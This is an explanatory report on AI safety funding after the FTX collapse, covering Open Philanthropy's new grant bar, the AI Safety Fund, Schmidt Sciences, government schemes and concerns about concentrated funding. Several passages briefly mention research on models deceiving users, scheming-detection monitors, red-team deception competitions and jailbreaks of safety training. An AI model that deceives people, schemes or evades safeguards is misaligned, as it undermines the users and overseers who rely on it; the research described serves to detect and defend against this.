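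The collapse probably hurt individuals most. Two-thirds of the regrantors' awards were for less than $50,000, and someone living on such a grant would soon have needed another. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place to apply, but in 2023 it had a shortfall of about $450,000 a month. That money would have paid for 18 more grants a month at the fund's median AI safety grant of $25,000. The FTX collapse contributed to the shortfall, but so did a rise in applications.

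### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new bar

In November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, paused most of its new funding commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism. He expected many more requests now that FTX was gone, and a fall in the stock market had left Open Philanthropy with less money. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small ones.

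The pause lasted until about the end of December. In *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Karnofsky (2023) explains how his staff set a new standard. They ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funds. They placed one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, since a group's first $1 million may be much more useful than its second.

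The staff then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year. If its investments earned 5 percent a year, spending about 8 percent of the starting capital annually would use it up in 20 years, while spending 5.5 percent would make it last 50. They used these figures to set a cutoff on the ranked list.

About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's past grantmaking in these areas, measured in dollars, was above the line for funding. Another 30 percent was in a lower tier that would qualify only under certain conditions, such as a grant taking little time to investigate. Between 40 and 70 percent would therefore still have received funding, and Karnofsky suggested 55 percent as a point estimate.

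The 55 percent figure covers only Open Philanthropy's own past grants, in biosecurity and effective altruism as well as AI, so it does not measure the share of FTX's grantees that Open Philanthropy rescued. It also does not mean that the budget fell by 45 percent. Karnofsky expected spending in these areas to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

A funder can become much more selective without spending less. Suppose it has $10 million and accepts all ten proposals it receives, each for $1 million. Another funder then collapses, and its ten grantees apply too. If the first funder now picks the best ten of the 20 proposals, it might take five from each group. Half of the collapsed funder's grantees would find new funding, but five groups with no connection to that funder would lose theirs.

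When a reader asked whether many projects would lose Open Philanthropy's support, Karnofsky said he expected more to lose it than usual, though with time for the groups to prepare. FTX's failure could therefore have affected researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund.

People disagreed about how strict the new standard should be. Some argued that Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend more. They said the researchers, their ideas and the earlier vetting had not changed, so each remaining dollar should do more good than before. Others replied that FTX had funded some weak projects, and that paying people for a few months while they looked for other work would be better than continuing to fund every project.

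Several readers also asked Karnofsky to publish the ranked list, and the leaders of a few groups offered to let him disclose their positions on it. Others objected that readers would treat a judgement about one grant as a judgement about the whole organization. One reader counted about 142 Open Philanthropy grants in the 18-month period. A public list would have let outsiders compare groups just above the line with groups just below it, which might have been a better test of what the money achieved than the FTX collapse.

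### Was the collapse a natural experiment?

FTX's failure was unrelated to its grantees' work, but a researcher using it as a natural experiment would also need to know which groups were exposed to the collapse and find similar groups that were not. The degree of exposure varied.

| Position in November 2022 | Effect of the collapse |
|---|---|
| Still waiting for promised money | An immediate shortfall |
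| Had received money but not spent it | A choice between keeping it and setting it aside, as ARC did |
| Had already spent the money | A possible demand for repayment |
| No FTX money | No direct loss, but a higher bar at Open Philanthropy |

If the grants mattered, the groups in the first row should have had fewer staff, fewer papers and more closures by 2024 than similar groups in the last row. FTX's grantees may have been unusual from the start, because regrantors often chose people they knew and many of the projects were new. The fairest approach would therefore be to compare changes since 2022 rather than levels (difference-in-differences). If researchers had enough momentum to sustain the work, the exposed groups should have found other employers or donors and caught up.

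The experience of ARC and the Center for AI Safety does not settle whether such groups could have managed without philanthropy. ARC's evaluations team published its GPT-4 results four months after FTX's bankruptcy, and the center published its statement on extinction two months later. Both appear to have done well despite losing a major donor. But if Open Philanthropy replaced the money within weeks, neither group lost much, and their success does not show how they would have done without donors.

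Groups without FTX money are also a flawed comparison, because their funding conditions changed twice in about a year. Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, as Berger reported, partly because Meta's share price fell. If a funder can safely spend 8 percent of its capital each year, a fall from $10 billion to $5 billion cuts its annual budget from $800 million to $400 million. So Open Philanthropy might have raised its bar for grants that winter even if FTX had remained solvent. Its assets later recovered, according to Longterm Wiki.

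The FTX collapse cut funding for safety research, but ChatGPT's release helped the field grow. Companies hired more safety researchers, governments began paying for evaluations, and more people wanted to enter the field. Someone who lost an FTX grant in November 2022 had much better prospects by the following summer. A quick recovery could therefore mean either that philanthropy had not mattered much or that demand happened to rise sharply soon after the collapse.

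It also made the field of 2024 very different from the one FTX had funded. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* (2023) that most of her grants had gone to groups that did not exist before 2021 or to research that had only recently become feasible. Apollo Research, for example, opened in May 2023. It had no FTX grant to lose, but it had to raise money after the Future Fund closed, and a comparison of groups that existed before the closure would miss that disadvantage.

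Fortune (2022) reported that charities might also have to return money they had already received, because a bankrupt company can sometimes sue to recover payments it made before it failed. Payments made in the three months before the bankruptcy were especially vulnerable. A group with $1 million in the bank might therefore have behaved as though it had nothing, even though a study that relied on grant records would have classed it as fully funded.

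Open Philanthropy could have reduced this fear by promising to cover any clawbacks, but decided against a general guarantee. One reader of its call for applications explained that such a promise could backfire, because lawyers seldom sue someone who cannot pay and a wealthy backer would make a grantee a more attractive target. Open Philanthropy did let people worried about repayment apply for replacement funding.

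Even with perfect records, there would be too few groups for a convincing result. Suppose that ten groups lost FTX money, ten similar groups did not, and each would normally have a 20 percent chance of closing within two years. If the loss doubled that chance, four of the exposed groups and two of the others would close on average. But if the loss made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 20 percent of the time. Evaluations and interpretability may not even have had ten exposed groups.

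A more promising design would compare FTX grantees who had received all their money by November 2022 with those still waiting for an instalment. If this difference came mainly from payment schedules, the two groups should have been similar in quality, and both would have faced the same stock market, higher bar for funding and surge of interest in AI. Large grants are more likely to be paid in instalments, so the study would have to compare grants of similar size. It would also have to include individuals as well as organizations to have a large enough sample.

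FTX's bankruptcy estate should have many of the payment dates, and Open Philanthropy knows who received its emergency funding. Without those records, the collapse is better evidence of how other funders respond to an emergency than of how much research a grant produces.

### How dependent was the field?

The episode shows that AI safety organizations could lose a major donor without closing, at least when another funder already knew their work. In November, Open Philanthropy granted a total of $6.41 million to ARC and the Center for AI Safety. It could afford this, though the sum was large compared with the roughly $25 million that Cotra estimates it recommended for technical AI safety in all of 2022.

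The grants the Future Fund would have gone on to make were harder to replace. The fund had committed about $32 million to AI safety in roughly six months, a rate of $64 million a year. Cotra reported that Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2023 had, by October, only about matched the total for 2022, so they had not grown by anywhere near $64 million. They reached about $40 million in 2024 and were on course for more than $130 million in 2025. The Future Fund's figure covers a wider range of work, and the fund might not have kept up its early pace. Even so, Open Philanthropy probably took more than two years to make up the difference.

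Staff were in short supply as well as money. Until October 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants. She started making grants in autumn 2022 and was soon working full-time on what she called "bailout grants", which she did until about January 2023. She had no time to run open calls or get to know academics who might want to work on safety. She thought the programme could easily at least double its grants if it had more staff.

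The Future Fund's regrantors had eased this shortage, since more than 100 people could look for projects at once. When the fund closed, the field lost most of its grantmakers for small AI projects, along with their budgets. This loss is the best reason to think the collapse slowed the field's growth. Open Philanthropy had money in 2023 that it could not spend quickly, so another donor with its own grantmakers would have reached people Open Philanthropy missed.

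The two funders were also less independent than they looked. Nick Beckstead, who had managed Open Philanthropy's three-person technical AI safety team and started its 2021 call for alignment research, left that year and went on to lead the Future Fund. His departure partly explains why Open Philanthropy had so few technical grantmakers in 2022. After the bankruptcy, former Future Fund staff advised Open Philanthropy on which grantees to help. These connections probably sped up the rescue, but they also meant that an applicant whom one funder had misjudged might not get an independent assessment from the other.

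The rescue left many groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy than before. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that if Open Philanthropy were to fail, "a large number of helpful projects have a much harder time getting funding". She thought this made it more cautious in public than many of the groups it funded. Open Philanthropy could step in for FTX in 2022 because none of its money was invested there, but no other AI safety funder was large enough to step in for Open Philanthropy.

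By 2026 money was plentiful again. Gizmodo reported that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, told the Financial Times it had suffered because of FTX but had "more than recovered". Regranting had also returned, and in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) wrote that the atmosphere seemed much like that of 2022.

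The new money depends heavily on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next big increase in funding to two stock market listings. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was probably higher than 10 percent. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed too, in which case the largest donors could lose much of their wealth at the same time.

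A crash in the value of AI companies would be harder for the field to absorb than the FTX collapse. In 2022, a large donor outside FTX could replace some of the grants, and AI companies were soon hiring many of the people who needed work. After a crash in AI, donors would have less to give just as the companies were cutting jobs. One person Chen consulted was less worried, reasoning that AI would probably also advance more slowly after a crash, which would make the lost funding less important.

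## Did company-backed and newer funders support different work?

FTX's failure left Open Philanthropy without a rival of similar size, but smaller funders soon appeared. In 2023 four AI companies and several donors created the AI Safety Fund, which pays outsiders to test models like the companies' own. Schmidt Sciences, a research charity founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced the first awards from its AI safety programme in 2025. The American and British governments also started grant schemes.

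These funders mostly supported evaluation work similar to what Open Philanthropy funded, but they gave smaller grants and focused more on biology. They gave little specific attention to interpretability until 2026. All of them started after researchers had shown that both kinds of work were possible, so they cannot have created either field.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October they announced the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The other donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which had not yet formally committed its share. The announcement does not break the total down by donor, so the companies could have given most of the money or a fairly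 small part.

The fund's main purpose was to develop evaluations and better methods of red-teaming, which means probing a model for harmful behaviour. The companies also had a political reason to pay for this, because earlier that year they had promised the White House to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. They presented the fund as part of keeping that promise.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. It began in 2024 by inviting selected researchers to apply, and awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. Two of the resulting projects concern biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with photographs and microscope images from real experiments. A model that can work out why an experiment failed may be more useful to an attacker than one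 that can only recall textbook facts.

Nemesys Insights, a private company, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, organized by the steps an attacker must complete. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports that a review of whether the prompts could help an attacker was delaying their publication.

The fund then issued open calls in November and December 2024. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and up to $500,000 for AI agents and synthetic media. Every project had to finish within a year. The fund received more than 100 proposals by the January 2025 deadlines and awarded 11 of them a total of just over $5.2 million in November 2025.

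Ten months is a long wait in a field where Cybench, the hacking benchmark that Open Philanthropy funded, went from hard to nearly solved in about 18 months. Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million through its 2023 benchmark call in about eight months, while the AI Safety Fund took two years to award $9.2 million.

The companies had expected other partners to contribute, but the fund grew by no more than $2 million in its first two years. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. By then the total had grown to about $12 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million after the two rounds, before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. In 2026 its *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds.

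### Can developers pay for tests of their own models?

A company that pays for tests of its own models has an interest in the results, so it might prefer lenient tests or agreeable researchers. Researchers who hope for another grant might also soften their conclusions without being asked. A fund shared by several companies reduces the companies' conflict of interest, since Google has no reason to protect OpenAI from an embarrassing result. It helps less with topics that all the companies would rather avoid.

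The fund's safeguards were fairly strong on paper. Meridian administered the fund independently, with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity also promised that criticism of the companies or other donors would not disqualify a proposal. The fund wanted grantees to release their work openly unless that would be dangerous.

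The fund's most important safeguard was probably its independent administrator, which it lost in 2025. All six people on the Forum's board work for its member companies, which now include Amazon and Meta. In a notice about the transfer, the AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection" to leading developers as an advantage. That connection could help the fund choose tests that companies will use, but it also gives the companies a more direct role in deciding who tests them.

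There is no clear evidence that the companies have used this influence improperly. Second-round applicants submitted their proposals before Meridian announced its closure, and it is unclear how much of the selection Meridian had finished. An outsider could not detect bias from the list of winners without comparing it with the roughly 90 proposals that failed.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity required projects to study models that companies had already deployed, and this rule may have mattered more than any attempt to influence results. Researchers seldom need the developer's permission to study deployed models, but the rule excludes unreleased and internal models, which outsiders know least about. It also makes interpretability difficult, because outsiders cannot see inside most of the leading commercial models. None of the 11 second-round projects has interpretability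 in its title.

The companies' priorities show more clearly in the fund's request for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous or sensitive task with and without AI. The fund wanted these studies to include people who had other help, such as internet access or coaching from an expert. Otherwise, researchers might credit the model with an improvement that a search engine could have produced. Many companies' safety policies depend on whether a model gives novices significant help, so this evidence is directly useful to them. Anthropic requested the same kind of trial in its own 2024 call for evaluations.

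The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, are also paying for a large laboratory study of this kind. Novices with internet access attempt a multi-step biological procedure, and half of them also have an AI model. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide when to release them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could learn from a positive result which model to use, and it helps that the companies don't decide when to release the results.

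The evaluator METR refuses company money, whereas Apollo Research, another evaluator, received one of the second-round grants to build monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model. Some developers offer their own products instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. Credits probably cost the company less than a cash grant, and they limit recipients to research they can do with Tinker.

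### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects in February 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Its announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), describes their purpose as finding practical methods for testing and evaluating language models. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing. Schmidt Sciences particularly wanted to involve academics, whose expertise it thought the field was underusing.

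Recipients of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety funding included Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Two more, Daniel Kang and Bo Li, work at the University of Illinois (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*).

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon received an award to study attacks that work on one model and then succeed on others. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, so the programme paid a director of a company whose models its researchers could test. He was already known partly for showing how to get around the safety training of ChatGPT and its competitors, so the charity is unlikely to have chosen him to protect OpenAI.

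Schmidt Sciences then broadened the programme. For 2026 it offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million for larger ones, each lasting one to three years. Its research agenda aims partly to explain why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or in long interactions. This is closer to Open Philanthropy's interest in misaligned models than to the AI Safety Fund's emphasis on biology and hacking. Its smaller awards include $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they already favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

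In a separate 2026 call for interpretability research, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect when a model is deceiving its users or steer it away from doing so. Applicants' tools had to outperform simpler methods that don't use a model's internals. The charity called this a pilot and said a much larger investment might follow if it went well.

It also planned a competition in which a "blue team" looks for deception that a "red team" knows about, but the blue team does not know what kind to expect. This is a harder test than many earlier demonstrations, in which researchers looked for a concept they had already chosen. A tool that finds only the deception its makers expected would be of limited use against a model that deceives people in a new way.

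Schmidt Sciences insisted on simple comparisons only after Redwood and Open Philanthropy had done so. It may have copied Open Philanthropy, but it could easily have set the same condition independently, because by 2026 anyone who followed interpretability would have known about the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

### Government grants

The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme, a quarter of it funded by Open Philanthropy, offered up to $800,000 per project. Its first deadline was in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. The programme mainly covered robustness and ways to monitor AI systems after deployment. These were established parts of computer science, and the programme did little to specifically encourage dangerous-capability testing or reverse-engineering networks.

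In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, which also runs its own tests, opened Systemic Safety Grants, an £8.5 million scheme for research on the risks of using AI throughout the economy. The first phase offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects. The grants mostly funded work on what happens when banks, hospitals and other organizations come to rely on AI, rather than on what a particular model can do.

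The institute's Alignment Project is larger and mixes money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and later grew to £27 million. The UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and the project funded 60 of them. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who will study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, which is far from both evaluations and interpretability.

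Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences support the project, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. A government institute that tests OpenAI's models therefore also distributes OpenAI's money. This is less of a conflict than if the money paid the institute's own testers, because the grants go to outside researchers. But mixing company and government money makes it harder to treat government funding as a separate judgement about which research deserves support.

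### How the portfolios differ

The table compares Open Philanthropy's grants in these fields with those of the two newer programmes. Its figure for a typical Open Philanthropy grant is the median of the 11 listed awards from the 2023 benchmark call, while the figures for the newer programmes are averages.

| | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Fund | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grants | 2022, after the 2021 call | 2024 | 2025 |
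| Main topics | Agent benchmarks, hacking, interpretability | Biology, hacking, agents | Testing methods; interpretability from 2026 |
| Usual recipients | Universities and new organizations | Nonprofits, companies and some universities | Academics |
| Typical project grant | $1.05 million | $330,000, then $470,000 | $370,000 |
| Project length | Up to two years | Up to one year | One to three years in the 2026 calls |

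Universities received seven of Open Philanthropy's 11 listed benchmark grants but only four of the AI Safety Fund's 11 second-round grants. The one-year limit may explain part of the difference. An organization that already employs researchers can start quickly, while a professor may need to recruit a doctoral student who will stay for several years.

The newer programmes also paid for projects, whereas Open Philanthropy helped to start organizations, so they are a weaker substitute for it than they appear from their budgets. The AI Safety Fund could support Apollo's work on scheming in 2025 because other donors had paid Apollo's salaries since 2023. Without those donors, the fund might have had the same money but fewer good applicants.

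### How many grantees overlap?

At least six of the AI Safety Fund's 11 second-round recipients also received grants from Open Philanthropy. The subjects in this table come from the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A dash means only that the recipient has no known Open Philanthropy grant for this kind of work.

| Recipient | Subject of the AI Safety Fund grant | Known Open Philanthropy support |
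|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming | General support |
| FAR AI | Gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities | $12 million to make grants to others |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for designing experiments | LAB-Bench |
| SecureBio | Harmful tasks that agents can carry out | $37,000 for a virology study |
| University of Illinois | Cybersecurity risks of agents | Kang's hacking benchmark |
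| University of Toronto | Sanctions in groups of AI agents | Grosse's interpretability work |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting disguised protein threats | – |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | – |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity | – |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI | – |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study | – |

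Counting institutions exaggerates the overlap between funders. The Toronto project has little in common with Roger Grosse's research and probably belongs to a different group. The five first-round Schmidt Sciences awardees named above work at four institutions. Open Philanthropy has funded AI research at all four, but often by other people. Kang is a clear case of two funders supporting the same person. He received grants from Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2023 calls and an award from Schmidt Sciences, and his university's grant from the AI Safety Fund is on the same subject as his earlier work. Surya Ganguli at Stanford also has support from two funders. He received an interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy and one of the UK's alignment awards for research on making training more predictable.

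Overlap can also mean that two funders paid for different parts of the same work. The AI Safety Fund supported the creation of the Virology Capabilities Test, and in March 2025 Open Philanthropy funded a study of how groups of experts perform on it (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). Earlier comparisons had used individual virologists, who may be easier for a model to beat than a team.

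The five recipients without known Open Philanthropy support are better evidence that the AI Safety Fund added something. They include two companies and Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore. The fund scored proposals partly on how they would advance equity in research, which may have helped it find people Open Philanthropy had missed.

### Did they arrive before the fields were visible?

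The companies announced the AI Safety Fund a month before Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks, so the fund was not a response to that call. But ARC Evals had published its GPT-4 tests seven months before the announcement, and Anthropic had already adopted a policy that depended on such tests. The fund's first open call came in November 2024, three months after Cybench. Its money may have increased the number of biology benchmarks, but researchers and companies had already recognised the need for them.

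Schmidt Sciences began funding evaluations later still. Its interpretability call came about six years after the first Circuits articles and a year after DeepMind began to move away from sparse autoencoders. Good results from that call could affect the field's future, but they can't explain its growth up to 2025.

Some recent funders are responding to demand that governments have created. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026. Some were meant to help a kind of regulator that did not exist in 2021, one that had the authority to test advanced models but lacked the means to do it well.

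### Why did the funders agree?

When several funders support the same work, their agreement is stronger evidence that the work is good if they judged it independently. Suppose half of all proposals are good and each funder judges a proposal correctly 70 percent of the time. If three funders independently approve a proposal, the chance that it is good is about 93 percent. If all three follow the same adviser, who is also right 70 percent of the time, the chance is only 70 percent.

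The funders were far from independent of one another, and the same few people appear in several roles. Tallinn gave through both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences supported the AI Safety Fund, METR and the UK's Alignment Project. Two of the four members of the Alignment Project's advisory board, Bengio and Kolter, had received money from Schmidt Sciences. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, then won one of the project's grants. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in the decision.

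Some of the connections were deliberate. With applicants' permission, the AI Safety Fund could pass strong proposals to other philanthropists. This saves everyone time and may get a good project funded when one funder cannot afford it, but the second funder may start its review with the first one's opinion.

It is harder to show that later funders imitated earlier ones. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call cited Apollo's 2023 demonstration of a model deceiving the person it worked for, and two years later Apollo won a grant to detect such behaviour. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for Apollo's early work, so it indirectly influenced what a later funder wanted. But the fund may simply have found the research persuasive, and might have cited the same result if a company had produced it.

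The choices that differ from Open Philanthropy's are better evidence of independent judgement. Schmidt Sciences supported a prominent critic of AI hype, the Alignment Project supported economists, and the AI Safety Fund paid for human trials by little-known groups. The portfolios overlap on topics such as agents and hacking, and the simplest explanation is that all the funders had seen what GPT-4 and its successors could do. The other funders would probably have supported some of this work without Open Philanthropy's example, though later and with fewer experienced groups to choose from.

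## What did reliance on a few funders leave out or distort?

The newer funders gave applicants more choice, but Open Philanthropy still supplied about 70 percent of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025. Critics argue that researchers with so few funders will propose whatever those funders like, and that unpopular ideas will go unfunded. They also object that a small circle of friends and colleagues judges one another's work.

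There is some evidence that reliance on a few funders caused research to be left out or distorted. The evidence is strongest for subjects outside evaluations and interpretability, such as whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, which a single donor decided not to fund. Within the two fields, philanthropists mostly backed people and let them choose their topics, at least until 2023.

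### How much came from the largest funder?

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts 2023 AI safety spending at $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Open Philanthropy provided 57 percent of that $80.3 million, or 60 percent counting the roughly $2 million of its gift to the LTFF that probably went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures, and SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, together accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total.

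The share falls quickly when company and government money counts too.

| Spending counted | Total for 2023 | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| The three funders | $80 million | 57% |
| Plus company safety teams ($32 million) and academic research ($11 million) | $123 million | 37% |
| Plus pledges from OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum ($20 million) | $143 million | 32% |
| Plus the British taskforce (£100 million, about $125 million) | $268 million | 17% |

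The last two rows include pledged money that took more than a year to spend, so they understate Open Philanthropy's share of what researchers received in 2023. The first row is the most relevant to a group that needed a grant, because a company's safety budget mostly pays the company's own staff.

By 2025 funding was more concentrated. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $400 million of the $554 million total, or 72 percent. It puts Longview Philanthropy at $60 million, SFF at $35 million, the Swiss foundation Macroscopic Ventures at $30 million and four smaller funders at $29 million combined.

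Several of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. But the share changes only slightly, to 70 percent, if we use Open Philanthropy's own lower figure of $351 million and count only the 86 percent of SFF's money that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The rise since 2023 is less certain, because the *Bulletin* covers more kinds of work and more funders than McAleese did.

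Whether other funders could replace a funder matters more than its share of funding. To cover Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. The *Bulletin* forecasts that Open Philanthropy's share will fall to about 56 percent in 2026, even though its giving should reach $1 billion, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing too.

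### Did researchers write proposals to please the funder?

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He adds that one programme officer's uncertain judgement can nearly decide whether a grantee survives. Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit if wealthy donors spread their money more widely, since he advises them and runs his own fund. His account also covers several causes, not only AI. Still, groups that depend on one funder probably consider its likely reaction at least sometimes.

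*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that calls for proposals framed around technical topics discourage researchers from proposing studies of human behaviour. Cost is a further deterrent, since a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a computational paper can cost less than $1,000.

The two calls it criticizes came from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so philanthropists are not the only funders with this preference. Open Philanthropy invited such work in 2023, through the companion to its call for agent benchmarks. But it awarded $2 million there, which was less than a tenth of what it spent on benchmarks and enough for six human studies at $300,000 each. It is hard to tell whether this was due to a shortage of good proposals or the funder's own priorities without seeing the applications it rejected.

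Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy originally planned to publish a list of the grants it decided against, with its reasons. It dropped the plan and became more guarded as AI policy grew more contentious. Outsiders therefore can't see what the largest funder turned down, and any list of neglected research depends heavily on the memories of rejected applicants.

Open Philanthropy did pay people to argue against its views. Its 2023 essay contest on AI drew 135 entries. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and forecasters debated the chance of various catastrophes. But Open Philanthropy already had ties to the institute, having recommended $6.3 million in grants to it the previous December.

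The winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy's staff were. Schukraft, who ran the contest, wrote that the essays had not, collectively, changed the views of even the staff who judged them very much. That could mean the judges were stubborn or the arguments were weak. A sceptic could still win money from Open Philanthropy, though an essay prize is much easier to win than several years of support for a research group.

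### A close community

The most detailed academic criticism is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), which asked how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. The paper studied four settings in which the community's members develop and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people worried about human extinction, had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

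They say funders helped build this community. They point to the FTX Future Fund, whose grants to organizations, researchers and media projects strengthened the community and spread its ideas to outsiders. They say members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, which gave the community influence well beyond its size.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this work to warn that a group that relies heavily on trust and reputation may become a monoculture, in which members seldom question shared assumptions. As a remedy, it proposes a code of practice requiring researchers to document their claims so that outsiders can check them.

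Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that the community is close-knit and that donors helped it grow, but their method is less suited to showing that donors changed anyone's conclusions. They chose settings where the community is especially active and deliberately left in-depth study of other groups, such as researchers on AI's present-day harms, to others. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether AI safety is more uniform than other young fields. People may also have sought out these funders because they already agreed with them.

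Interviews with insiders suggest more disagreement than an outsider might expect. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might develop and what could go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but opposition to such views was stronger than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, and the publisher, FAR AI, is one of Open Philanthropy's grantees. Insiders can also argue fiercely about details while sharing assumptions that an outsider would question.

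Critics blame interpretability's popularity partly on funders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Language researchers at universities complained that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and rediscovered existing methods. Some academics joined in anyway. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in a 2024 paper that students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

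Funding probably helped make interpretability popular, mainly through fellowships, but it did not stop researchers from changing their minds. Redwood Research lost confidence in interpretability while relying on general support from Open Philanthropy, and MATS fellows published some of the most damaging results on sparse autoencoders. Funders that punished dissent would not have kept supporting either. The complaint that researchers rediscovered existing methods is harder to answer, because it concerns people the community failed to consult.

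Transformer also reports practical reasons for relying on a small circle of people. Grantmakers and employers take longer to assess a stranger than someone they already know. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. When the field was young, many academics dismissed concerns about AI catastrophe as fringe, so people in the field had few outsiders to consult. This last reason is weaker now that the subject is popular in computer science departments.

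The site published an article about the dangers of a small network of donors, and it discloses that Coefficient Giving, the largest of those donors, is its main funder. This is modest evidence that Coefficient Giving's grantees can criticize it.

### How Open Philanthropy chose technical grants

Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours is the fullest public account of how the largest funder made these decisions. She joined the funder in 2016 and spent more than six years on research. After FTX collapsed, she recommended about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. By then, everyone who had worked on the funder's technical AI safety programme had left. She took charge of the programme in late 2023.

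She said that most technical grants between 2015 and 2022 depended on a judgement about the applicant: "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She thought this was reasonable, but she also wanted to know which problem each line of research addressed, why it might succeed and how success would help to prevent an AI takeover. If someone pointed out that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted a better answer than that a funder should support a range of things.

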